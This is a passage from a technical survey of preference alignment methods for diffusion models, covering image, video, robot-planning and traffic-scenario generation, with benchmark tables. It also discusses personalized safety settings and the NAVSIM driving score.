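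Diffusion-DPO trains the model towards the exact noise added to the preferred image and away from the noise added to the rejected one. DDSPO, a method by Kim and colleagues, keeps the random noising but replaces these targets with the predictions of two networks, a winning one and a losing one. Because a network's prediction is an average over possible images, the target depends less on one stored image.

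One way to get the two networks is to fine-tune one copy of the model on the preferred images and another on the rejected images. (*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) uses preference models as guidance during sampling instead.) The other way, which needs no human labels, uses the frozen reference model as both networks, with the full prompt for the preferred side and a damaged prompt for the rejected side. To improve prompt matching, Kim and colleagues removed 40% to 70% of the words at random. The preferred half of the loss then keeps the model close to its original predictions, while the other half pushes it away from what it would predict with much of the prompt missing.

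They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on data from 200,000 prompts and gave every method the same pairs.

| Method | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.425 | 0.315 | 13.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 0.372 | 18.02 |
| DSPO | 0.484 | 0.379 | 18.28 |
| DDSPO | 0.505 | 0.382 | 16.39 |

Most of the gain in prompt matching comes from the artificial pairs, since Diffusion-DPO also achieves it. The stepwise targets add a smaller improvement and reduce the damage to FID. That damage may be partly due to the difference in style between the prompts and the photographs used to measure FID. When Kim and colleagues reused unrelated winning images with a damaged prompt instead of generating losing images, the GenEval score was still 0.489.

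For general image quality, they also compared methods trained on people's choices in Pick-a-Pic.

| Method | HPSv2, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SD 1.5 | HPSv2, SDXL | PickScore, SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 26.95 | 21.14 | 27.89 | 22.27 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 27.25 | 21.34 | 28.55 | 22.61 |
| SPO | 27.50 | 21.41 | 29.21 | 23.11 |
| DDSPO, human pairs | 27.60 | 21.50 | 29.09 | 22.71 |
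| DDSPO, no human labels | 27.46 | 21.35 | 28.78 | 22.70 |

SPO has the highest scores on SDXL, so a judge of noisy images seems worth the extra work when the goal is visual quality. More surprisingly, DDSPO without any human labels (last row) scores slightly higher than Diffusion-DPO with them, which suggests that Diffusion-DPO learns rather little from the human choices.

#### Changing the weight of each step

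The original loss weights the rater's choice equally at all noise levels. *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts the finished image from each noisy one in a single step and applies the preference to that prediction. This gives more weight to errors on noisier images, because the squared error in the predicted image equals the squared error in the predicted noise times $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$, which is 1 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ and 99 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$.

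Shi and colleagues argue that such large values push the logistic function into its flat region, so very noisy steps contribute little. A correction for the earlier part of the path has the same effect on the least noisy steps, so the middle of the path has the most influence. They report gains of 3.3% to 6.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.0% to 3.1% on SDXL. However, the flat-region argument holds only for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the model ranks a pair wrongly, the logistic loss is steep, and a factor of 99 makes the update larger.

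### Learning from single "good" and "bad" marks

People often react to one image at a time, for example by liking or deleting it. Diffusion-KTO (2024) learns from these reactions without pairing the images. It compares the implicit reward of a single image, $s = B(e_{\text{ref}} - e_\theta)$, with a baseline $z$, which it estimates from how far the model has moved from the reference on average. Training raises $\sigma(s - z)$ for good images and $\sigma(z - s)$ for bad ones.

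This objective ranks the two models from the earlier example correctly when $z = 0.5$. Model 1 has $s = 2$ on the good image and $s = -1$ on the bad one, which gives $0.82 + 0.82 = 1.64$. Model 2 has $s = -1$ and $s = -6$, which gives $0.18 + 1.00 = 1.18$. Each term has a maximum of 1, so a huge error on the bad image can't make up for a worse result on the good one. Marking each image separately also lets a rater reject both outputs for a prompt.

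Unpaired marks can give results at least as good as pairs. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, Diffusion-KTO had the highest HPSv2 score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (27.89), and Fu and colleagues measured an ImageReward of 0.56 for it, against 0.17 for Diffusion-DPO. They also found that its CLIP score fell from 0.348 before fine-tuning to 0.342, so its images looked better but matched their prompts slightly less well.

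### Real recordings as the preferred sample

A pair of generated samples is of little use if both are bad. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in videos of people moving. CogVideoX-5B generated such poor limb movements that annotators would have struggled to choose a winner from its samples, so *RealDPO* uses real videos as the winners.

The RealAction-5K dataset contains clips of everyday activities that were collected by keyword, filtered first with a vision-language model and then by hand, and captioned in detail by another model. For each caption, the generator then produced three videos from different starting noise to serve as the losers. It did this only once, before training, so training remained as simple as in Diffusion-DPO.

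Testers ranked the results of five methods, and Cheng and colleagues converted the rankings into win rates.

| Method | Overall quality | Motion quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.2 | 59.1 |
| LiFT | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| VideoAlign | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 |

LiFT and VideoAlign both rely on learned reward models. Supervised fine-tuning made the generator worse, so the contrast with the model's own mistakes seems to matter. These win rates are better for ranking the methods than for measuring the gaps between them, because they average 65%, while ordinary win rates among five methods would average 50%.

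Using real videos as winners and generated videos as losers also has drawbacks. The two differ in many ways that don't matter to viewers, such as camera noise and compression, and the loss doesn't separate these differences from the quality of the movement. Every loser is also a typical output of the model, so raising the error on losers risks damaging what the model already does well.

### Stored pairs or online rewards?

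Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed set of images, many of them from other generators, and gets no feedback on the new images its own model would produce. Online reinforcement learning scores new images in every round, but it has to generate them and needs a reward that stays reliable as the model changes. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on SDXL.

| Method | Training signal | PickScore | CLIP | Aesthetic score |
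| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | None | 0.223 | 0.334 | 6.07 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Stored pairs | 0.227 | 0.340 | 6.05 |
| Inversion-DPO | Stored pairs | 0.232 | 0.341 | 6.24 |
| D3PO | Preferences over denoising steps | 0.223 | 0.338 | 5.99 |
| DDPO | Online reward | 0.222 | 0.336 | 6.10 |
| IterComp | Learned reward models, in several rounds | 0.232 | 0.340 | 6.22 |

Training on stored pairs gives a clearly higher PickScore than DDPO, but the comparison favours the pairs because PickScore was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset they came from. DDPO's result also depends on which reward it optimised. IterComp, the stronger of the two reward-based methods, performs almost the same as Inversion-DPO.

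When a program can check the goal, however, online reinforcement learning appears to work better than DPO. In the Flow-GRPO experiments described earlier, it beat DPO with the same number of images per group. The program gives the online method an accurate reward without human labour, and no such reward is available when the goal is general appeal.

DPO can also run in rounds. *PrefPI* uses this version as a baseline for generated trajectories. In each round, the current policy produces a new batch, a ranking rule selects preferred and rejected trajectories, and DPO trains on random pairings of the two. The preferred buffer holds 40 episodes from the top 40% of successful trajectories, and the rejected buffer holds 50 of the lowest-ranked ones. This gives the model feedback on its current mistakes without policy gradients, but it still needs a way to rank trajectories. Because the policy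 from the previous round serves as the new reference model, the implicit KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves within a round, and the policy can drift further over many rounds.

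## How can preferences be added through conditioning or guidance?

Fine-tuning builds one set of preferences into the denoiser's weights, so users with different tastes would each need their own fine-tuned model. Conditioning modules and guidance avoid this by keeping the preference separate from the pretrained weights. Researchers first developed both techniques to control what an image shows, and later used them for preferences.

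### ControlNet's trainable copy

*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ControlNet, which makes a generated image follow an edge drawing, a depth map or a human pose. Such spatial instructions are hard to put into a prompt. ControlNet freezes a block of the pretrained network, $F(x;\Theta)$, and makes a trainable copy of it with weights $\Theta_c$. The copy receives the block's usual input $x$ plus the control signal $c$, and ControlNet adds the copy's output to that of the frozen block:

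$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are "zero convolutions", linear layers whose weights and biases start at zero. At the first training step $Z_1(c) = 0$, so the copy receives the same input as the frozen block. $Z_2$ also outputs zero, so $y_c = F(x;\Theta)$ and the enlarged network behaves exactly like the pretrained one. LoRA also leaves the pretrained model's output unchanged at the start of training.

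A layer that starts at zero can still learn. Suppose $Z_2$ is a single weight $w$ multiplying the copy's output $h$. The derivative of $wh$ with respect to $w$ is $h$, which is not zero, so the first update moves $w$ away from zero. The derivative with respect to $h$ is $w$, which starts at zero, so the copy starts to learn only at the second update. The control signal's influence then grows gradually, and no randomly initialized layer disturbs the pretrained features.

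ControlNet's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 covers the 12-layer encoder and the middle block. The training loss is the ordinary denoising loss with the control signal as another input. *OmniControlNet* (2024) points out that the original design needs a separately trained ControlNet for each kind of control. The design is still used, for example in *Text2Thermal* (2026) to generate thermal images.

### IP-Adapter's second attention branch

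An edge map has a value for every location in the image, but the style of a reference picture or the taste of a user does not. IP-Adapter, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2023 so that a picture could serve as a prompt, feeds this kind of information in through cross-attention, the layers in which the denoiser reads the text prompt. Each image location forms a query and compares it with a key for every word. It then takes an average of the words' values, using a softmax to turn the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1. IP-Adapter adds a second branch for the new condition:

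$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V'$$

The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt, and $K'$ and $V'$ come from the new condition. Both branches share the queries $Q$, and $d$ is the dimension of each key. Only the matrices that produce $K'$ and $V'$ need training.

The separate softmax keeps the new condition from taking attention weight away from the prompt. Suppose one location gives two words weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the new condition joined the same softmax and scored as high as the first word, the weights would become 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41, and the prompt would lose about 40% of its weight. With two branches, the words keep their original weights in that layer.

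ControlNet and IP-Adapter are trained on images paired with their conditions, not on judgments of which image is better, so they carry control signals rather than preferences. But IP-Adapter's second attention branch accepts any vector, including one that describes a person. *ICG* (2026), a system that generates cover images, uses the same attention formula to feed in user features.

### Four choices as a description of a user

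Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, combined the second branch with preference training in a method called PPD. They wanted one model that gives each user $u$ the optimum for that user's own reward:

$$p(x \mid c, u) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x,u)/\beta\big)$$

Raters who disagree then no longer have to share a single reward.

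The diffusion model needs some description of the user. An ID number would work only for users in the training data, so PPD instead gives four of the user's past choices to LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, and takes one of that model's internal states as the user embedding. Each choice consists of a prompt, the preferred image and the rejected image. To check that these embeddings distinguish people, Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the user from the embedding. Among 300 users, the right one was in the classifier's top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance.

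The base model was the image generator Stable Cascade. Training used the Diffusion-DPO loss and updated only the new attention layers. Only the trained model received the user embedding, not the reference model. Some training examples had the embedding set to zero, so the finished model also works for an unknown user. The data came from Pick-a-Pic, with 800,000 image pairs labelled by about 5,000 users.

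The first experiment used three artificial users, each of whom always preferred the image that scored higher on one automatic measure.

| Method | CLIP (prompt match) | Aesthetic score | HPS (human preference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Cascade | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the original human labels | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with user condition | 32.26 | 5.56 | 25.78 |
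| PPD | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| A separate Diffusion-DPO model for each user | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

PPD's single shared model achieved between 54% and 77% of the improvement that the separate models achieved, but it can mix preferences. Although each user in training had only one preference, blending two users' embeddings produced images with intermediate scores.

For real users, GPT-4o judged the results by looking at four of a person's choices and predicting which of two new images that person would like. It correctly predicted 83% of known choices, excluding cases where its answer depended on the order of the images. It chose PPD over Stable Cascade 83% of the time for users in the training data and 78% of the time for new users (the paper's abstract gives 76%). Stable Cascade had no preference training, so some of this advantage must come from general improvements that any user would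 like. Comparing PPD with unconditioned Diffusion-DPO, or with PPD given another user's embedding, would isolate the effect of personalization.

Later methods obtain the user embedding in different ways. *PrefGen* (2025) also extracts it from a multimodal model, but separates features that identify the user from features that describe what the user likes. It then adjusts the result to resemble the text embeddings that the generator already takes as input. *Premier* (2026) learns an embedding for every training user and represents a new user as a weighted combination of these. Only the weights have to be fitted, so the result is more stable when the new user has made few choices.

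### An embedding fitted to a planner's user

PPD computes the embedding with a second network. Ng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners*, search for it directly. Their planner generates movements for simulated robots, and an embedding $z$ of 16 numbers tells it which style of movement to produce. (An earlier planner, *AlignDiff* (2023), takes the desired strengths of particular behaviour attributes as its condition, and needs a model that measures those attributes.)

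The planner first learns to respond to $z$ during pretraining, which uses no rewards or preferences. It denoises a segment of a recorded trajectory, while a small network summarises the rest as an embedding of 16 numbers between 0 and 1. The embedding helps the planner predict the missing segment, so similar movements end up with similar embeddings.

Adaptation then freezes every weight. It starts from two random embeddings, $z^w$ and $z^l$, and adjusts $z^w$ until the planner denoises the user's preferred trajectories as well as possible. It does the same with $z^l$ for the rejected ones. The loss is the ordinary denoising loss, and the two embeddings do not interact until sampling:

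$$\dot\epsilon = (1+u)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, z^w, t) - u\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, z^l, t)$$

The sampler applies ordinary classifier-free guidance to $\dot\epsilon$, so each denoising step takes three predictions: one with $z^w$, one with $z^l$ and one with no embedding. The best value of $u$ was only 0.02, and including the rejected side improved scores by 1% to 3%.

Ng and colleagues compared their fitted embedding with full DPO fine-tuning, rank-8 LoRA and guidance from a reward model. They used six standard datasets of simulated hopping, running and walking, with 10 to 100 preference pairs each. The embedding scored highest overall, and its lead grew as the number of pairs fell. With few pairs, the other methods often made the planner worse than before adaptation, but the embedding improved it even with 10. All the methods peaked at about 5,000 updates. The fine-tuned models then deteriorated,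 rapidly after 30,000 updates, while the embedding, which has only 32 numbers to change and so little room to overfit, stayed nearly level.

The proposed method had its own form of pretraining, which the fine-tuning baselines lacked, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of freezing the weights from that of pretraining. The preferences in this experiment also came from a program that picked the trajectory with the higher task score. In a smaller test with real people, three users each labelled 100 pairs of successful walking movements and described what they were looking for, such as gentle hopping with fairly fast strides. When shown samples from this method and the two best baselines, they chose this method's in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging evidence about style, but it comes from only three people and one simulated walker.

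Freezing the planner also limits the preference embedding to selecting among behaviours the planner learned from its data. The embedding does not prevent the planner from making an unsafe movement in the preferred style.

### Safety limits that depend on the user

Image generators usually apply one content rule to everyone. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a medical teacher and a parent setting up an account for a child need different rules. Its method, PSA, uses a second attention branch, as PPD does, with an embedding that describes which content a user should see.

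No existing dataset recorded which kinds of content individual users would accept, so the researchers built one, called Sage, from 1,000 simulated users. A program sampled attributes such as age, religion and health, and GPT-4.1-mini inferred each user's limits from them. The personalized training covers seven categories, including violence, sexuality and self-harm. It leaves out illegal content, intellectual property infringement and political content, which they think a system should suppress for everyone.

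For each sensitive concept, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe version of it, and an image generator produced an image from each. The safe image is preferred if the user bans the concept, and the unsafe image is preferred if the user allows it and the prompt asks for it. The same two images can thus form opposite preference pairs for two users. The dataset has 44,100 prompts. Training again uses the Diffusion-DPO loss.

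Lei and colleagues tested five profiles, from permissive (L1) to restrictive (L5). The table gives the results for SDXL. "Flagged" is the share of images from Sage's prompts that automatic classifiers labeled inappropriate, and SafetyDPO is a fine-tuned model that applies one rule to all users.

| Model | Flagged | HPS (human preference) | Aesthetic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 58.0% | 0.284 | 5.90 |
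| SafetyDPO | 46.5% | 0.261 | 5.37 |
| PSA, L1 | 39.0% | 0.302 | 6.05 |
| PSA, L3 | 29.1% | 0.301 | 5.81 |
| PSA, L5 | 9.6% | 0.287 | 5.51 |

The profile matters on SDXL, where the flagged share falls by a factor of four between L1 and L5. It matters much less on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the share fell from 50.5% without PSA to 25.6% at L1, the most permissive profile, and 20.3% at L5. More than 80% of the reduction therefore occurred even at L1. The smaller model seems to have learned mostly to avoid flagged content regardless of profile.

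In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each image respected its user's own limits. On SDXL, PSA's images passed 68% of the time for users in the training data and 65% for new users. The best alternative, which had a language model rewrite the prompt for each user before SafetyDPO generated the image, scored 57% and 54%. GPT-4.1-mini had also invented the users' limits, which may favour a method trained on those limits, although its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human experts. Concepts missing from the training data were harder to suppress. A stricter classifier flagged 35% of images of these concepts, compared with 12% for familiar ones.

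### Guidance from a preference classifier

Conditioning modules work inside the denoiser, while guidance adjusts only the denoiser's output at each step. In *PC-Diffusion*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier $S(x_t)$ that gives a noisy image $x_t$ a preference score between 0 and 1. They aim to sample from $p(x_t)\,S(x_t)$ instead of $p(x_t)$.

Multiplying the Gaussian of an ordinary denoising step, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, by $S$ favours images with higher scores. If $\log S$ is roughly a straight line with slope $g$ over the width of the Gaussian, the product is another Gaussian with the same variance and its mean moved to $\mu + \sigma_t^2 g$. With $\sigma_t = 0.5$ and a slope of 2, for example, the mean moves by 0.5. The guided step is therefore

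$$x_{t-1} = \text{ordinary step} + \gamma\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log S(x_t)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Robot researchers use the same kind of correction with a safety cost in place of the preference score.

The classifier learns from preference pairs with a version of the Diffusion-DPO loss, in which $S(x_{t-1})/S(x_t)$, the ratio of guided to unguided step probability, replaces the ratio between the trained and reference models:

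$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta T\log\frac{S(x^w_{t-1})}{S(x^w_t)} - \beta T\log\frac{S(x^l_{t-1})}{S(x^l_t)}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues call this training reference-free. Training the classifier does not require running two copies of a large denoiser, though the frozen generator still serves as the reference during sampling.

The theory only loosely supports the method, which is best understood as a heuristic and judged by its results. Multiplying a step's probability by $S(x_{t-1})/S(x_t)$ gives probabilities that sum to 1 only if $S(x_t)$ equals the average of $S(x_{t-1})$ over the possible next images, and the loss does not enforce this. The derivation also uses $\gamma = 1$, but the experiments used 25,000. After each step, the sampler also checks whether the score has fallen and, if it has, adds the noise back and repeats the step, up to five times.

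The table below shows how often PC-Diffusion, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored higher than other versions of that model. The first number in each cell is for PartiPrompts, a general set of test prompts, and the second is for the HPS benchmark prompts.

| PC-Diffusion against | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 62% / 75% | 83% / 83% | 71% / 66% | 59% / 58% |
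| Diffusion-DPO | 57% / 51% | 71% / 69% | 65% / 55% | 43% / 54% |
| SPO | 50% / 43% | 63% / 55% | 45% / 36% | 61% / 72% |
| Diffusion-KTO | 57% / 52% | 43% / 41% | 52% / 52% | 45% / 52% |

The classifier did better than Diffusion-DPO in seven of the eight comparisons and about as well as SPO and Diffusion-KTO. A classifier can also check whether an image matches a depth map or a pose, so the same method can replace ControlNet. When used this way, it had a better FID than ControlNet for three of seven kinds of control.

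Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PC-Flow*, extended the method to flow matching, where the guided velocity is

$$v' = v - \gamma\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla\log S(x_t)$$

The factor $t/(1-t)$ is 9 at $t = 0.9$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $t = 0.1$. Guidance is therefore strongest when the image is mostly noise, which is also when a classifier has the least information about the image. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by attaching extra tokens to a frozen generator. The tokens read the generator's internal features and predict people's preference for the finished image. At $t = 0.8$, these predictions were more accurate than those of the other noisy-image reward models tested in the paper.

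On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PC-Flow raised the aesthetic score on PartiPrompts from 5.57 to 5.94 and the CLIP score from 34.4 to 35.0, while PickScore hardly changed (22.53 to 22.63). When people chose the most appealing of five generators' images, they picked PC-Flow's 29% of the time and the original model's 14%. Wang and colleagues say PC-Flow matches DPO with much less training. However, they compared its images only with those of pretrained generators, none of which they had trained with DPO, so the evidence for this claim comes from the results for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

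A classifier can also represent one person's taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns a small set of visual preference dimensions that all users share, then uses each user's past choices to fit a personal reward in those dimensions. That reward guides a frozen generator, so adding a user requires neither fine-tuning nor a new generator.

### A preference model as classifier-free guidance

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* gives a preference the role that the prompt usually has in classifier-free guidance. A DPO-trained model supplies the prediction "with" the preference, and the reference model supplies the one "without" it. The method, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), runs both models at each step and combines their predictions:

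$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

At $w = 0$ this is the reference model, at $w = 1$ the DPO model, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond what training achieved. If the DPO model had reached its optimum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, the guided sampler would aim for

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{w} \propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp(w\,r/\beta)$$

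Doubling $w$ therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$, but can be done after training. In the earlier example with three pictures, a model trained at $\beta = 1$ makes picture C 37% of the time, and $w = 2$ would raise this to 71%. A real sampler only approximates this distribution, because it combines predictions at each noise level rather than the probabilities of finished images.

An adjustable strength also lets users train the preference model lightly, which reduces overfitting, and then amplify its effect. A contrastive version, cPGD, does not use the DPO loss. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected images, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and adds $w(\epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-)$ to the reference prediction.

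The next table shows how often images scored higher than those of the original, unaligned model, averaged over six automatic scores and two sets of prompts.

| Model being guided | Without guidance | With PGD | With cPGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 50.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| SDXL after Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% | 74.8% | 71.2% |
| SDXL after SPO | 76.9% | 80.6% | 82.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50.0% | 63.7% | 68.8% |
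| Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Diffusion-DPO | 63.8% | 66.1% | 71.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Diffusion-KTO | 69.9% | 73.4% | 70.6% |

On SDXL, guiding the original model works better than replacing it with the published Diffusion-DPO model (70% against 65%). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PGD only matches Diffusion-DPO, and cPGD is slightly behind Diffusion-KTO. The published models had different training settings, but guidance also works better on SDXL when all the methods learn from the same data. After training on the HPDv3 dataset, PGD scored 10.07 on the HPSv3 preference model, cPGD 9.24 and DPO 8.26, compared with 7.08 for the original model.

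The guidance also transfers to models that other teams had already aligned. The second, third, fifth and sixth rows show results for these models combined with modules trained from the original model, and every combination improved on its starting point. Raising $w$ to about 6 improved the scores. Beyond that, the scores fell, and the images became less natural and eventually chaotic.

### Conditioning and guidance compared with fine-tuning

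Fine-tuning takes more work before the model is used, while guidance adds computation each time the model generates a sample.

| Method | What training changes | Extra work per sample | Changing the preference at run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | None | Load another model |
| LoRA | A small correction to each matrix | None once merged | Swap the correction |
| User-conditioned attention (PPD, PSA) | New attention projections | About 6% more time in PSA | Change the user embedding |
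| Fitted embedding for a planner | 32 numbers per user, after special pretraining | Three predictions per step | Change the embeddings |
| Preference classifier (PC-Diffusion) | The classifier | A classifier gradient at each step, plus any retries | Change the strength or swap the classifier |
| Preference model as guidance (PGD) | A whole copy of the model, or two for cPGD | About twice the time | Change the strength or swap the copy |

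PSA and PGD are lightweight in different ways. PSA's adapter has 22 million parameters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2.5%) but 348 million on SDXL (12%), and each additional user then needs only 16 kilobytes of storage. PGD leaves the original weights untouched but saves nothing in training, since it still fine-tunes a full copy, and both models must stay in memory during sampling. A single model can learn to imitate cPGD's combined predictions and keep its advantage, which removes the extra sampling time.

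Few experiments directly compare frozen models with fine-tuned ones. Ng and colleagues compared a frozen model with full fine-tuning and LoRA using the same preference labels, but only on simulated locomotion. For images, the PGD experiments compare guidance with DPO fine-tuning, and the PC-Diffusion experiments make the same comparison for image scores but not for training time. Dang and colleagues gave all their baselines the same added attention layers, so their table shows what is lost by sharing one model between users, not by freezing the original weights. Lei and colleagues measured time and storage only for PSA. The evidence that frozen models can match fine-tuned ones is therefore reasonably good for general image preferences, but for motion it comes from one group's simulations.

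A conditioned model also depends on receiving the right condition. If a service gives the permissive L1 profile to someone who needs L5, the share of SDXL images flagged rises from 9.6% to 39%, although the model is working as designed. Guessing the condition from personal attributes works less well than asking the user. When PSA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 received only a user's demographic profile, its images respected the user's limits 38% of the time, compared with 51% for only the list of banned and allowed categories and 64% for both. Lei and colleagues therefore recommend that users set their own limits explicitly, and that a fixed safety rule apply to everyone regardless of personal settings. Anyone who can change the embedding can change the model's behaviour, so a requirement that must hold for all users has to be enforced by a mechanism that doesn't depend on the embedding.

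## How are the requirements of a domain written into the training signal?

Developers can't train a model on a requirement such as "stay on the road" until they turn it into something a computer can calculate. They mainly do this in five ways, and each loses part of the requirement.

| Encoding | What training receives | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based score | One number for each output | Which rule the output broke, and anything that no rule covers |
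| Differentiable cost | A number and the direction that lowers it | Requirements with no smooth formula |
| Preference pairs ranked by a score | Which of two outputs scored better | How much better it was, and whether either was acceptable |
| Tree of expert criteria | Labels for each output's strengths and faults | How serious each fault is |
| Hard constraint | Whether an output is allowed and, often, how far it is from being allowed | Differences in quality among allowed outputs |

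Robotics and driving researchers use several of these. For example, PACT, a method for robot policies, uses cost functions, and the driving planner FeaXDrive uses rewards for feasible trajectories.

### The NAVSIM driving score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark that scores driving plans by fixed rules. A planner receives sensor data from a real recording and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulator moves a virtual car along that plan while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The benchmark calculates five subscores, each between 0 and 1.

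| Subscore | How the benchmark sets it |
| --- | --- |
| Collision (NC) | 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car is ever too close to a collision at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
| Progress (EP) | Distance covered, as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover |
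| Comfort (C) | Whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits |

The total is the Predictive Driver Model Score:

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

These are still the default weights, and *ReactDrive* (2026) uses them unchanged.

Suppose a van ahead stops suddenly. In trajectory A, the car brakes hard and stops just behind the van, while in trajectory B it keeps its speed and hits the van. The plain sum below includes collision and drivable area as two more terms with a weight of 5 each, so its weights total 22.

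| | A: brakes hard | B: hits the van |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | 1 | 0 |
| Drivable area | 1 | 1 |
| Time to collision | 0 | 0 |
| Progress | 0.2 | 1 |
| Comfort | 0 | 1 |
| Plain weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| NAVSIM score | 0.08 | 0 |

In the plain sum, B loses 5 points for the collision but gains 4 for progress and 2 for comfort, so it wins. A larger collision weight would fix this case, but to be safe in every case it would have to exceed the largest total the other terms could contribute. Multiplying by zero removes the need to choose such a weight, because the product stays zero regardless of progress.

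The softer penalty for static objects again allows other subscores to offset a collision. If the van were a concrete barrier and the other subscores stayed the same, B would score 0.29 and beat A.

More progress in some scenes can also outweigh a collision in another, because the benchmark averages the scores over scenes. A planner that scores 0.90 in each of 100 scenes averages 0.90. A faster version that scored 0.92 in 99 scenes and 0 in the one where it hit a cyclist would average 0.911 and rank higher. Raising a scene's score by 0.02 takes only about five percentage points more progress.

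If developers use the score as a training reward, zero is still a finite reward, so collisions become rarer but don't disappear. A score of zero also doesn't show how bad the collision was. If every trajectory in a GRPO group has a collision that incurs the full penalty, they all score zero, and the model can't learn from them that a slow bump is better than a fast crash.

### Driving costs as preference pairs

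A differentiable cost provides a gradient as well as a score, so a sampler can use it for guidance. *Direct Preference Optimization-Enhanced Multi-Guided Diffusion Model for Traffic Scenario Generation* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined such costs with preference pairs. Its model, MuDi-Pro, generates traffic movements for testing self-driving vehicles in simulation. The model has separate costs, or guides, for colliding with other vehicles, leaving the road, missing a waypoint and departing from a target speed.

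At each denoising step, the model predicts a clean trajectory $T$, and the sampler shifts it to lower the chosen cost $J$:

$$T' = T - \alpha\,\Sigma\,\nabla J(T)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the guidance strength, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the denoising step, and the gradient is with respect to the noisy trajectory. Strong guidance can push vehicles into movements that real traffic never makes. Yu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to work better with the guides. They started with MuDi, a version with an added layer that takes the choice of guides as input, so one model can handle different combinations.

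MuDi-Pro is MuDi fine-tuned on pairs of generated trajectories for the same scene. The trajectory with the better guide score is marked as the winner, so no human labels are needed. The loss is that of Diffusion-DPO, except that it replaces the denoising error at one random noise level with the distance between the stored trajectory and a new one that the model generates with guidance switched on. Fine-tuning therefore includes the effect of the guides. The ranking uses only the value of each guide score, so this stage would also work with a score that has no useful gradient. But the ranking ignores the size of the difference. A trajectory that misses a parked car by a metre and one that misses it by a centimetre could both beat the same trajectory that crashes, and the loss would treat the two pairs alike.

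Even before fine-tuning, 13.9% of the vehicles and other agents in the training part of nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, counted as having collided in their past trajectories. Most were parked or had stopped slightly off the road. The cost penalised them for standing there, and models trained on it made parked cars accelerate away. Yu and colleagues excluded these cases from both the training loss and the evaluation. Without this filtering, MuDi's vehicle collision rate was 2.24% instead of 0.20%.

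The next table shows results on nuScenes with the guides against collisions and leaving the road. The models can run with or without information about what the vehicles did next in the recording, but generating new scenarios requires running without it. CTG++ is an earlier diffusion model.

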